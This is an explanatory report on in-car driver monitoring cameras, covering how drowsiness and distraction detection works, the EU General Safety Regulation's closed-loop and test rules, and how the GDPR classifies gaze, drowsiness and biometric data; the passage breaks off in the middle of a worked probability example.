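# Driver monitoring under GDPR, the EU AI Act and IEEE Ethically Aligned Design

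## How driver monitoring works and who uses the data

A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software in a vehicle to estimate the driver's state. Most systems judge whether the driver is attentive and awake. Some also estimate the driver's identity, mood, or ability to take back control from an automated system. Many early systems worked indirectly. Volvo introduced one in 2007 that inferred tiredness from the car's position in its lane, and Mercedes-Benz followed in 2009 with one that analysed steering. Other systems film the driver's face, as General Motors' hands-free driving system has done since 2017. Since 7 July 2026, every new car and van in the European Union must have a system that warns a distracted driver, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026).

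A camera that films a driver's face handles personal data, and the software that analyses the footage often meets the legal definition of artificial intelligence. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and AI Act are therefore both relevant, as is voluntary ethics guidance from IEEE, an international association of engineers. How each applies depends on what a system measures, what it keeps and who receives the result.

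### Crashes that involve tired or distracted drivers

Fatigue is hard to detect after a crash. Police can test a driver for alcohol, but the impact wakes a drowsy driver (Macek, *Wake Up Call 2026 Update*, 2026). US police reports recorded a drowsy driver in only 1.5% of fatal crashes in 2023. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Drowsy Driving in Fatal Crashes, United States, 2017–2021* (2024) estimated the share at 17.6% for those years. The study started with crashes that federal investigators had examined in depth, but even they could not establish the state of 41.4% of drivers, or of 82.9% of the drivers who died. The foundation filled these gaps with a statistical model that used factors such as time of day, crash type and the driver's age, then applied the model to fatal crashes nationwide. The estimate has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 11.9% to 23.4%, and a drowsy driver's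 involvement in a crash does not prove that drowsiness caused it.

Police records undercount distraction too. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) counted it in 8% of fatal crashes and 12% of all police-reported crashes in 2024, while its *Driver Electronic Device Use in 2024* cites an estimate of 29% for all crashes. The gap is similar in Europe. *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025), a review for Britain's vehicle standards agency, reports that British police listed fatigue in 3.3% of fatal collisions and distraction in 6.4%. It cites European estimates of 10–25% of all collisions for fatigue and 10–30% for distraction.

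### From the camera to the warning

A typical camera system uses infrared to film the face in the dark without dazzling the driver. In each video frame, software finds the face and places landmarks at the corners of the eyes, along the eyelids and around the mouth. It uses these landmarks and the image of the eye to calculate the position of the head, the direction of gaze and how far the eyelids are open. A common measure of eyelid opening is the eye aspect ratio, roughly the height of the eye opening divided by its width. When the ratio falls below a threshold, the software marks the eye as closed in that frame. Eyes differ in shape, so a single threshold works poorly for some drivers. *Improving Driver Drowsiness Detection via Personalized EAR/MAR Thresholds and CNN-Based Classification* (2026) describes a system that calibrates the threshold to each driver before the journey, which raised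 detection accuracy by 2–3% over a fixed threshold.

A single camera frame is weak evidence of drowsiness or distraction, because a closed eye may be a blink and a driver looking away may be checking the mirror, so the software combines measurements over time. Euro NCAP, the programme that awards safety ratings to new cars in Europe, treats an eye closure of one to two seconds as a microsleep, three seconds or more as sleep, and a gaze away from the road for three to four seconds as a long distraction. It also counts repeated short glances, because they are typical of phone use. When the estimated drowsiness or distraction crosses a limit, the car shows a symbol, sounds a chime or vibrates the seat. Some cars also make the emergency brake react earlier. Systems built for other purposes log the event, whether or not they warn the driver.

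The data contain less personal information at each stage of processing. A camera frame shows a recognisable face, a gaze direction is a pair of angles, and the final estimate may be a single word such as "drowsy". A designer can have the software delete each frame as soon as it has taken its measurements, or keep the frame and send it elsewhere, and the driver would notice no difference.

The best-known measure of drowsiness is PERCLOS, the percentage of eyelid closure over the pupil over time. Its usual definition, from a 1994 driving-simulator study, is the share of a minute during which the eyes are at least 80% closed. In a video, as *A Novel Neural Network Model Based on Real Mountain Road Data* sets out, this becomes a simple division:

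PERCLOS = closed frames ÷ total frames × 100%

A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 1,800 frames in a minute. If the driver's eyes are at least 80% closed in 270 of them, PERCLOS is 270 ÷ 1,800, or 15%, which is nine seconds of the minute.

The US Federal Highway Administration's *PERCLOS* (1998) summarises the laboratory evidence for the measure. Fourteen men stayed awake for 42 hours. Every two hours they spent 20 minutes pressing a button whenever a light appeared, and the researchers counted each slow or missing response as a lapse. For the ten men whose video was usable, the correlation between PERCLOS and lapses over a whole session ranged from 0.67 to 0.97. It was weaker minute by minute, which is the timescale on which a car has to act. In a follow-up with four of the men, sounds and vibrations meant to counter drowsiness had little effect beyond the minute in which they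 occurred. A warning may therefore give a drowsy driver just enough time to pull off the road.

PERCLOS has no natural cut-off. *Moderate-to-Severe OSA and Objective Drowsiness Are Associated with Driving-Related Accidents*, a simulator study of people with sleep apnoea, counted drivers as drowsy at a PERCLOS of 30% or more, or after a single two-second eye closure. Under the 30% criterion, the driver with 15% would count as alert.

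### Steering and body signals

Many older systems detect drowsiness from the way the car is driven, without creating images of the driver. A tired person makes fewer small steering corrections and more large, sudden ones, and drifts more within the lane, which the car's existing sensors can detect. These systems generally work only at higher speeds, and crosswinds or bumpy roads can cause errors. *Vision-Based Driver Drowsiness Monitoring* (2025) notes that driving often deteriorates only when the driver is already quite impaired. When the car steers itself, the steering provides no information about the driver.

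Physiological sensors measure brain activity, heart rate, breathing or the electrical conductance of the skin, and can detect fatigue earlier than a camera. Brain signals are the most accurate source but require electrodes on the head, which *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (2025) judges infeasible in real driving for now. *Sensing Technologies and Physiological Parameters for Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection* (El Sahmarany, Alkhaldi and Alzahrani, 2026) reviews less awkward options, including electrodes in the steering wheel and breathing sensors in the seat belt. These avoid the problems that glare and sunglasses cause for cameras, but they collect data about the body that gaze tracking does not require.

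### Accuracy outside the laboratory

Published accuracy figures are often very high. The system with personal thresholds, for instance, classified eyes as open or closed with 99.1% accuracy. At that rate the software would misread about 16 of the 1,800 frames in a minute, which would change PERCLOS by less than one percentage point. The main difficulties now are therefore keeping the eyes in view through changing light, sunglasses and head movements, and using eye closure to make a correct judgement about a person.

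Euro NCAP's targets for 2026 suggest how hard detection is. According to Deans and colleagues, the programme recommends that a system detect 80% of long distractions, 60% of short distractions and phone use, and only 40% of cases of drowsiness, microsleep or sleep. It also recommends no more than one false distraction alert every 20 hours of driving and one false drowsiness alert every two hours. These are targets for manufacturers and do not measure how cars on the road perform. Deans and colleagues found no independent assessment of the aftermarket systems that fleets buy, and no published standardised comparison of factory-fitted ones. They suggest that the low detection targets may reflect the state of the technology or a deliberate effort to limit false alerts, since annoyed drivers may switch the warnings off. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) now includes a road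 drive, after which the programme may withhold points for a system that drivers would find hard to accept.

Driver monitoring might improve if models are trained on the individual driver. *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals* (Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which four men wore a sensor wristband in a partly automated car on public highways. Models trained on one man's data classified his awareness into four levels with 92.68% accuracy, while models trained on several men reached 54%. The first figure is probably too high, because each 30-second sample began three seconds after the previous one and the researchers divided the samples at random between training and testing, so the test data overlapped heavily with the training data. Large differences between individuals are still plausible,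 but a system that adapts to a driver has to keep a profile of that driver, which reduces the driver's privacy.

*Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (Qiu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines cabin video with heart-rate and skin signals to recognise when driving places high demands on a person. The system missed 17.37% of high-demand cases when it had to give an answer for every sample, but only about 5% when it could decline to answer and trigger a precautionary response instead. Accuracy also varies between groups of drivers, which the AI Act's data requirements address.

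### Five installations

The same camera can serve very different purposes. The five installations below cover most of the range and differ mainly in what data leaves the car.

The simplest form of driver monitoring is a factory-fitted system in a private car that measures the driver's gaze and eyelids and gives warnings. For the warnings that EU law makes compulsory, the system must run as a closed loop, in which data are processed only within the system, no third party has access to them and they are deleted immediately after use. The system holds measurements briefly, for example the last minute of eyelid readings, and the driver sees only the warning. Drivers seem to tolerate this kind of camera. *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) reports a survey of 3,475 US owners of Subaru cars with such a system, in which 87% kept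 it on for most or all trips.

A car may also use the same camera to save short videos of the cabin, perhaps around a crash or a doubtful detection, and upload them to its maker. This function is separate from the warning, which works as before. Manufacturers have a good reason to want the clips, since suppliers told Deans and colleagues that much larger volumes of training data had helped to improve detection in recent years. The maker then has footage of the driver's face, and possibly of passengers, on its servers. Its engineers and any contractors who label the clips for training can watch them.

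Fleet cameras face the driver, and employers or platforms use them to record, warn or score working drivers. Seeing Machines' Guardian, a well-documented example, warns the driver by sound, light or seat vibration and sends each risky event to a centre where trained analysts review it. If they confirm fatigue, they notify the fleet manager, who can order a break or end the shift. Managers can also see past events in a web portal. Fleet products can store the type of alert and video from inside and outside the cab, and one product ranks drivers by the distance travelled at risk. Some fleet devices share no data, such as the Rear View Safety RVS-350, which has no internet connection and only sounds an alarm.

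In the fourth installation, software infers the driver's emotion from facial expression, classifying it as, say, stressed or calm, and changes the music or lighting to suit. It can use the same facial landmarks as a drowsiness detector and differs mainly in the label it assigns. A cautious design keeps only the current estimate, while a more ambitious one stores a history of moods and reactions in the driver's user account, where the carmaker and perhaps the music service can see it.

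Finally, an availability monitor checks whether the driver of an automated car can take back control. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot lets the driver read e-mail in certain motorway traffic, but it will not engage unless the camera can detect the driver's head and both eyes. United Nations rules for such systems require at least two signs of availability within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate movement of the head. If these are missing, the car warns the driver, and if the driver does not react, the car issues a takeover request within 15 seconds. The car does not need to keep the eye measurements after the check, but the same rules require a recorder that logs when the automated system was active and when it asked the driver to take over, including requests made because the driver was unavailable. Investigators can use that log after a crash, and it may help to decide whether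 the driver or the manufacturer was responsible.

### The three frameworks

The GDPR is a binding EU law on personal data. The European Parliament and the Council adopted it in 2016, and it has applied directly in every member state since May 2018. It mainly regulates the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. In the installations above, this may be the carmaker or the employer who runs the fleet, and several parties can share the role. The law also gives rights to the people whose data is processed, including drivers and their passengers.

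The AI Act is also a binding EU regulation. The same two institutions adopted it in 2024, and it takes effect in stages. It regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, whether or not they handle personal data. Most duties apply to the provider, which supplies an AI system under its own name, and some apply to the deployer, which uses the system professionally. A haulage company with fleet cameras is a deployer, but a private motorist is neither.

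*Ethically Aligned Design* is a book of guidance on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems, written for the engineers who design them, their employers and policymakers. IEEE, a professional association, published the first edition in 2019. IEEE also develops technical standards that industry uses widely, but it has no power to make law. Carmakers are free to ignore the guidance, and no authority checks whether they follow it.

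## What EU vehicle-safety law requires

Separately from the GDPR and the AI Act, EU law requires a carmaker to obtain type approval, the official certification of a vehicle type, before selling a new model. Type approval now requires driver monitoring and limits what the compulsory systems may do with data. The main law is *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), usually called the General Safety Regulation. It states the duties in general terms and leaves thresholds and tests to delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the European Commission adopts.

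### Compulsory systems and their dates

Article 6 requires seven systems in new motor vehicles: speed assistance, an interface for fitting an alcohol interlock, a drowsiness warning, a distraction warning, an emergency stop signal, reversing detection and an event data recorder, which stores technical data about a crash. Two of the seven monitor the driver. The drowsiness warning (DDAW) judges alertness "through vehicle systems analysis", using signals such as steering. The distraction warning (ADDW) alerts drivers who stop paying attention to the traffic. Neither definition mentions a camera, but the delegated act on distraction requires the system to follow the driver's gaze, and in practice carmakers use a camera for that.

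Both duties apply to cars, vans, buses and trucks, and each took effect in two steps. Authorities first refused approval to new vehicle types without the system, and two years later they stopped registering any new vehicle without it.

| System | New vehicle types | All new vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness warning | 6 July 2022 | 7 July 2024 |
| Distraction warning | 7 July 2024 | 7 July 2026 |
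| Distraction warning, small series and special-purpose vehicles | 7 July 2026 | 7 July 2028 |

The later dates in the last row come from *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026), which gives small manufacturers two more years to adapt their production. It also exempts small-series cars in which the reference point of the driver's seat is no more than 450 mm above the ground, as in some low sports cars. *New cars* (2026), an information page from the French government's Service Public, defines a small series as fewer than 1,500 vehicles a year. Owners of older cars do not have to fit the new equipment, but according to the page, manufacturers may drop some older models that cannot take it.

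Availability monitors fall under Article 11, which covers automated vehicles, and are required only in cars where a driver may still have to take over. The United Nations rules described in the previous section set the monitors' technical requirements.

### The closed-loop rule

Article 6(3) bars drowsiness and distraction warning systems from continuously recording or keeping any data beyond what their purposes require. This allows the brief storage that any warning needs. However, the article does not list those purposes, so a carmaker might argue that improving its detection software is one. The delegated act leaves less room for that argument because it lets the distraction warning keep only the data that the system needs to function.

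The processing also has to stay within a "closed-loop system", a term that Article 3 of the regulation does not define. On the ordinary reading, the data never leave the warning system. Article 6 uses the same phrase for the event data recorder but explicitly lets national authorities obtain the recorder's contents for accident research through a standardised interface. The rule for the two warnings provides no such access.

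Third parties may not access the data at any time. On its plain wording, this excludes insurers, data brokers and the police, and the article makes no exception for drivers who consent. The article does not make clear whether the carmaker is a third party, but the closed-loop requirement makes this less important, because data on a carmaker's server have already left the system.

Finally, the system must delete the data immediately after processing, but it is hard to decide when processing ends. The delegated act allows a carmaker to adapt the warning to earlier events and to the driver's behaviour, for example by sounding it sooner for someone who has already ignored two alerts. A car that does this has to keep at least a count of past alerts. Images and gaze angles have no comparable use once the software has read them, so the system must delete them almost at once.

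Article 6(3) applies only to the two compulsory warnings. It does not cover availability monitors, aftermarket fleet cameras, software that infers mood, or clips that a carmaker saves for its own use, all of which remain subject to the GDPR. A single camera may supply both a compulsory warning and one of these other functions, and the article does not specify how its limits apply to images used for both.

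### When the distraction warning must sound

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) contain the thresholds and divide the driver's surroundings into zones, as seen from a fixed eye point 635 mm above the seat's reference point. The zone that triggers a warning lies below a plane that slopes 30 degrees downward from the eye point. It includes the driver's lap, the gear lever, the lower dashboard and often the touchscreen. It excludes the windscreen and windows, with a margin of 10 degrees around them, as well as the roof and anything more than 55 degrees to the left or right. Carmakers may extend the zone into these areas.

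At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn the driver after at most 3.5 seconds of looking into the zone. From 20 km/h up to that speed, the limit is 6 seconds. The system may take another 1.5 seconds in "non-nominal" situations, in which conditions that the carmaker has declared in advance make detection harder. Sunglasses or low sun might qualify. The distance that the car covers in the meantime follows from a simple conversion:

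distance in metres = speed in km/h ÷ 3.6 × seconds

| Speed | Normal limit | Distance | Extended limit | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 6 s | 33 m | 7.5 s | 42 m |
| 49 km/h | 6 s | 82 m | 7.5 s | 102 m |
| 50 km/h | 3.5 s | 49 m | 5 s | 69 m |
| 130 km/h | 3.5 s | 126 m | 5 s | 181 m |

Because the permitted time drops at 50 km/h, a driver at 49 km/h can travel 82 m looking at a phone before the car has to react, much further than a driver going just over 50 km/h.

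The clock measures one continuous gaze. A flicker of the eyes or an error in the image must not reset it. Each carmaker sets the length of interruption to ignore, which must be at least 50 milliseconds. This tolerance makes a warning more likely, because the count continues through the interruption, although Carscoops' *Every New Car In Europe Now Spies On Your Face* (2026) describes it as a safeguard against false alarms.

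Several kinds of distraction do not have to trigger a warning. A driver who alternates three seconds on a phone with one second on the road never looks away long enough to reach the limit, although Euro NCAP's ratings do count repeated short glances. A driver who looks at a phone held up against the windscreen, or turns to talk to a passenger, is looking outside the compulsory zone. The annexes do not require warnings for other behaviour, including "cognitive distraction", in which the driver's eyes are on the road but the mind is elsewhere, but carmakers may add them.

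The warning combines a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, and it may grow stronger until the driver looks up. The driver must be able to switch it off manually, but it comes back on each time the driver starts the car.

The carmaker decides whether the switch turns off the whole system or only the warning. If it turns off only the warning, the camera can keep tracking the driver's gaze. If the driver tapes over the lens, the system must detect that its sensor registers no light and show a constant failure signal. The car may also automatically suspend the system while an automated or assisted driving function is active, if that function has its own suitable driver monitoring.

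### Cameras without identification

The distraction warning has to work without biometric data about anyone in the vehicle. The European Commission's annexes define biometric data narrowly, much as the GDPR does, as data from technical processing of bodily or behavioural traits that can establish or confirm who a person is. The annexes allow cameras and limit the ban to identification, so the software can measure eyelids and gaze angles but cannot compare the face with a stored template to find out who is driving.

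The ban on identifying the driver affects the personal calibration that improves accuracy. The annexes allow the system up to a minute of driving at 20 km/h or more to calibrate itself, so it can adjust to the driver's eyes on every journey without identifying them. A warning system that recognised the driver's face to load settings from an earlier journey would break the rule. The ban does not cover a separate function that recognises the owner and adjusts the seat, but that function must be lawful under the GDPR.

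### What the approval test measures

Type-approval authorities and technical services (the testing bodies that work with them) check the distraction warning in a short practical test. The carmaker proposes points for the test driver to look at. These must include at least one in each of 14 places, such as the driver's lap, the glove box, the instrument cluster and the infotainment screen, except places that the vehicle lacks or that lie outside the warning zone. The driver looks at each point once at 20–35 km/h and once at 50–65 km/h, on a track or in a simulated setting. Before each measurement, the system must have judged the driver attentive for at least 15 seconds.

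It is a miss if the system gives no warning within 4 seconds at the higher speed or 6.5 seconds at the lower one. Both limits include half a second for measurement uncertainty. After a miss, the testers try the same point up to twice more, with a different distracting action each time. The system fails the test if it misses both retests at any one point.

This is a fairly forgiving standard for a system that misses at random. Suppose that a vehicle has all 14 places, which gives at least 28 measurements, and that the system misses each long gaze with probability m, independently of the others. Its chance of passing is then:

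(1 − m³)²⁸

A system that misses one long gaze in five passes about 80% of the time, and one that misses three in ten still passes about 46% of the time. The test finds consistent blind spots much more reliably, such as when the camera cannot see the driver looking at a particular screen, because the system would miss every attempt.

The practical test requires only one driver. By default, this person wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair apart from eyebrows, although the carmaker may allow any of these. The driver's eyes must be no more than 10 cm in front of or behind the reference point and no more than 5 cm above or below it, unless the carmaker uses a recognised standard that covers a similar or larger area. A system can therefore pass without being tried on a driver with glasses or a beard.

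For evidence about other drivers, the carmaker must submit results from repeated tests with human drivers. The file must state how many people took part, describe their demographics, and show that the system works for a representative part of the EU's drivers. The technical service reviews the file, but the annexes do not require it to repeat the tests.

The test has no pass mark for false alarms. The annexes require carmakers to minimise them in real driving, but the spot-check counts only missed warnings. Carmakers that want to be sure of passing therefore have a reason to make their systems sensitive, which may help explain the complaints about beeping. Reviewers cited by Carscoops report that cars mistake normal blinking and head movements for drowsiness, and n-tv's *In Neuwagen sind nun Kameras Pflicht* (2026) reports that the noise annoyed testers.

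Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341 sets a separate test for drowsiness. The spot-check for distraction would not transfer well, because a test driver can be told to stare at the glove box but not to become drowsy. Failing a system over one undetected point would also be severe, since Euro NCAP itself recommends a detection rate of only 40% for drowsiness. Under Article 6(3), the drowsiness and distraction systems must not issue separate alerts at the same time, or confuse the driver, when a single action triggers both.

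### Who enforces the rules

National authorities enforce the regulation mainly by controlling access to the market. Under Article 16, they must refuse approval to a new vehicle type that does not comply. If new vehicles of an existing type do not comply, the authorities must prohibit their registration and treat their certificates of conformity, the documents showing that each car matches an approved type, as no longer valid. This is a strong sanction for defects the authorities can see, because a carmaker loses sales of any model that cannot be registered. Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the general law on vehicle approval, contains the wider rules on market surveillance and penalties.

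Under the annexes, inspectors at periodic roadworthiness tests must be able to see whether the system's failure signal works. Where the vehicle's technology allows, they can also use an electronic interface to check that the system functions and that its software is intact. By 7 July 2027, and every five years after that, the Commission must report on whether the regulation's safety systems work as intended and how convenient they are for users.

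### The dispute over verification

Much of the criticism since July 2026 concerns whether anyone will check compliance with the closed-loop rule, not the rule itself. Ismail (2026) argues in *In-Car Cameras Are Now Required in Europe. US Isn't Far Behind* that requiring a closed loop is very different from enforcing one. Privacy advocates cited by Carscoops object that regulators have set up no independent audit of carmakers' compliance.

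The details of type approval largely support them. The technical service has to confirm that the system meets all the technical requirements, including the closed loop, but the prescribed tests cover only gaze and warnings. The carmaker must document the system's inputs, triggers, warning zones and limitations, but not where data are stored or whether the car transmits them. An approval body could ask for such evidence on its own initiative. To verify a closed loop, it would have to examine the software or monitor the car's data connections, and the test procedure provides for neither.

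Critics also point to the industry's record. Ismail cites a *New York Times* investigation into General Motors and Honda, which shared driving scores with data brokers. Some brokers sold the scores to insurers, who used them to raise premiums. The scores described how people drove and did not come from the EU's compulsory warnings, so the case is evidence about incentives but does not show a breach of Article 6(3).

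A more direct allegation concerns Volvo, which, according to Carscoops, admitted that its driver monitoring processes real-time data on external cloud servers. The report is third-hand, since Carscoops relies on the newsletter Risky Business, which cites the Belgian broadcaster VRT. It is also unclear from the report whether the data come from the compulsory warning or from another function that uses the same camera. If they come from the warning, the practice is very hard to reconcile with the closed-loop rule, but if they come from another function, it may be lawful, depending on whether it complies with the GDPR. An approval test that does not examine data flows cannot show which function the data come from.

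n-tv reported in July that even data-protection advocates were satisfied with the new rules. Service Public tells French drivers that the technology complies with the GDPR and stores no personal or biometric data. That assurance goes further than the law, which allows any storage the warning needs, and Service Public cites no inspection to support it. The rule is strict, and drivers have good reason to prefer it to a mandate without data limits, but for now they depend largely on the carmaker to follow it.

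### The 2025 simplification proposal

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify several vehicle laws, including the General Safety Regulation. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (COM(2025) 993) would change that regulation only by exempting electric goods vehicles between 3.5 and 4.25 tonnes from the duty to carry a speed limiter, because their heavy batteries put them in a class with stricter rules than those for comparable diesel vans. Article 6, the drowsiness and distraction warnings, and the closed-loop rule would stay as they are.

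The tests could still change. In the same document, the Commission announced that it would evaluate the general type-approval law in 2026, aiming for fewer laboratory tests, more virtual testing and closer monitoring of vehicles in use.

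## What kind of data GDPR sees

Vehicle-safety law limits how the two compulsory warnings may use data, while the GDPR covers any use of a cabin camera that involves personal data. Applying the GDPR requires establishing whether the data are personal, who is responsible for them, whether they belong to a specially protected category, and what legal ground permits the processing.

The main official interpretation of the GDPR for cars is the European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) *Guidelines 01/2020 on processing personal data in the context of connected vehicles* (2021). The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the national data-protection authorities that adopted them through the Board also enforce the GDPR. The guidelines predate the requirement to fit cars with a distraction warning and several of the court rulings below. They focus on private motoring and leave monitoring by employers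 largely to national labour law, although the Board expects many of its principles to apply to commercial vehicles too.

### Gaze angles and scores as personal data

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. In its 2017 *Nowak* judgment, about a candidate's exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. A drowsiness score meets this test because it describes the driver's state and determines whether the car sounds an alarm. A bare gaze angle meets it too, since the software calculates the angle only to judge the driver. The EDPB also treats much less intimate data, such as mileage and wear on parts, as personal data, even if several people drive the car.

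It is less obvious that the driver is identifiable, because a gaze angle does not include a name. Under recital 26 of the GDPR, identifiability depends on the means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB points to the vehicle identification number (VIN), which can connect technical data to a person through other files. In a 2023 dispute between car-parts dealers and the truck maker Scania, the Court held that the VIN is personal data only for those who reasonably have the means to link it to someone. A carmaker with customer records usually has those means.

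The Court took this relative approach further on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P). After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors on whether they should receive compensation. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the people who commented about Deloitte. A lower court annulled that decision in 2023, and the Court of Justice set the annulment aside (Court of Justice of the EU, *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data*, 2025).

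The Court held that the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions. It also held that coded data are not personal for everyone in every case. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains that this depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. The duty to inform people about recipients, however, depends on the controller's position when it collects the data (Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025)). The case concerned the data-protection regulation for EU institutions, but the ruling carries over to the GDPR because the definitions are identical (Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*).

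If a carmaker replaces the VIN on a set of gaze angles with a random code and sends the set to its camera supplier, the angles remain personal data for the carmaker as long as it can reverse the code. They may not be personal data for the supplier if it has no realistic and lawful way of finding out who was driving. The carmaker must still tell drivers beforehand that the supplier will receive the data. Video is harder to de-identify because the face stays recognisable after the VIN is removed. In a small haulage company, even a score alone may identify the driver, since the supervisor can check the shift roster.

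The better view is that a closed-loop warning processes personal data, even if the data never leave the car. The relative approach raises a doubt, because arguably nobody can identify the driver from angles that nobody can retrieve. However, the camera first captures a recognisable face, and the GDPR's definition of processing covers collection and erasure without setting a minimum duration. The EDPB's treatment of local processing also implies that the data are personal. It places some functions that run entirely inside the car outside the GDPR, but only because they serve a private activity. The main difficulty is finding someone whom the law holds responsible for the data.

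### Maker, supplier, employer or nobody

The GDPR does not apply to a natural person's "purely personal or household activity". The EDPB applies this exemption to in-car functions that transfer no personal data to a controller or to a processor (a party that handles data on a controller's behalf). One of its examples is an application that sounds a signal or vibrates the steering wheel when the driver strays over a white line. A distraction warning in a private car works similarly.

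The exemption covers private individuals, not the companies that provide the technology. Under Recital 18, the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that supply the means for such private processing, and the EDPB names car manufacturers as an example. But in a closed loop, a carmaker that designs the software and never receives any data may be neither a controller nor a processor, in which case the recital would not cover it.

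The carmaker is arguably a controller anyway, because it chooses the camera, the measurements and the storage time. In a 2018 case about notes that Jehovah's Witnesses took on doorstep visits, the Court held that a joint controller does not need access to the data. The counterargument is that the carmaker designs a product that the driver operates, and that EU law sets the purpose of the compulsory warning. The GDPR allows a law that sets purposes and means to name the controller, but the General Safety Regulation does not name one. In a 2016 declaration, German data-protection authorities and the country's car industry association treated whoever reads out the data from an unconnected car, usually a repair shop, as the responsible party.

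If the German approach is right, a private car with a working closed loop has no controller. This matters little while the loop stays closed, because there would be nothing to disclose in response to an access request. Once the data leave the car, whoever decided to collect them is responsible. The EDPB's recommendation that makers design for privacy from the start therefore matters most where there is no controller, although recital 78 only encourages producers to do so.

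The household exemption is also limited for drivers. In *Lindqvist* (2003) the Court refused it to a woman who published details about her colleagues on the open internet, and in *Ryneš* (2014) to a man whose home security camera also filmed a public footpath. A cabin-facing camera does not film the street, but a driver who posts a clip of a passenger online is in much the same position as Lindqvist. Taxi drivers and couriers cannot rely on the exemption while they work, because driving is then a professional activity.

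The controller is easier to identify in the other installations. A carmaker that uploads cabin clips is the controller because it decides why and how to do so. Its supplier is a processor while following the carmaker's instructions, but becomes a controller if it uses the clips to improve products it sells to others. An employer that installs fleet cameras is normally the controller, and the camera company and its analysts are processors, though the camera company also becomes a controller if it reuses footage for its own purposes. Two companies that decide together why and how to process the data are joint controllers under Article 26, and must agree on who informs drivers and who answers their requests.

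### Faces, gaze and the special categories

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special-category data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. These categories include health data and biometric data that identify people. A single cabin camera can produce data inside and outside these categories, depending on what the software does with the image.

Much like the rules for the distraction warning, Article 4(14) defines biometric data by their capacity to identify a person. Article 9 treats them as special-category data only when the controller processes them to uniquely identify someone, so a film of a face is not special-category data in itself. If the car compares the face with a stored template to unlock the doors or load the owner's seat settings, Article 9 applies, and the controller will usually need explicit consent. The EDPB recommends offering a key or code as an equally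 convenient alternative, keeping the encrypted template inside the vehicle and never storing the raw images. A drowsiness detector may measure the same facial landmarks, but it falls outside this part of Article 9 if it doesn't compare them with anyone's template. The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly.

A gaze angle alone is ordinary personal data, since it shows only where somebody looked. A long record of eye movements could reveal signs of neurological disease, which doctors look for in such movements. The risk depends on the length of the record and how it is analysed, so a system that deletes each angle within seconds creates little of this risk.

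The EDPB also asks for special care with data that may reveal an offence, such as data showing that a vehicle crossed a white line. Article 10 protects this kind of data separately. Many countries prohibit drivers from holding a phone, so a fleet camera that records "phone use" with a name and time could produce such data. The EDPB recommends processing it locally under the driver's full control, and considers external processing forbidden apart from some exceptions. A service that sends these events to a review centre is hard to reconcile with that guidance, although a camera's label is weaker evidence of an offence than a police finding.

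### Is drowsiness health data?

Article 4(15) defines health data as personal data related to a person's physical or mental health that reveal information about their health status. Examples in Recital 35 include information on a person's "physiological or biomedical state", whatever its source. Drowsiness is a physiological state in the ordinary sense, so the text gives some support to treating a drowsiness score as health data.

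An August 2022 judgment on inferred data (C-184/20) provides more support. Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded body to declare private interests, and an ethics commission published such declarations online. They included the name of a spouse or partner, from which a reader could deduce the person's sexual orientation. The Court noted that Article 9 protects data "revealing" some characteristics, such as political opinions, but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, which might suggest that the second group needs a more direct link between the data and the characteristic. It rejected this narrow reading because the GDPR aims for strong protection and because the definition of health data itself contains the word "reveal". Data from which someone can deduce a protected characteristic are therefore special-category data.

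Two later judgments extended this reasoning. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the controller wants it. In the *Lindenapotheke* case of 2024, it held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even if it is only probable that the medicines are for the customer. A lawyer for a monitored driver could combine these rulings to argue that eyelid measurements are health data, because heavy eyelids suggest fatigue and persistent fatigue suggests illness, even if the inference is uncertain and the fleet manager has no interest in the driver's health.

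However, the 2022 judgment does not decide whether fatigue is health information. It settled that information revealing sensitive facts indirectly counts as sensitive, and nobody disputed that sexual orientation was sensitive. A drowsiness score reveals tiredness, which most healthy people feel after a short night or a long shift. Inferring illness from tiredness is a further step, and one score is poor evidence for it. A partner's name is much stronger evidence of sexual orientation, and an order for medicine is much stronger evidence of a health condition. If any weak hint were enough, an order for strong coffee late at night might also be health data, and Article 9 would lose much of its meaning.

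The strength of the inference depends heavily on how many scores the controller keeps. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 5% of drivers have a sleep disorder, that the system flags these drivers on 10% of journeys, and that it flags everyone else on 2%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a driver has the disorder after a single flagged journey is:

(0.05 × 0.10) ÷ (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 21%

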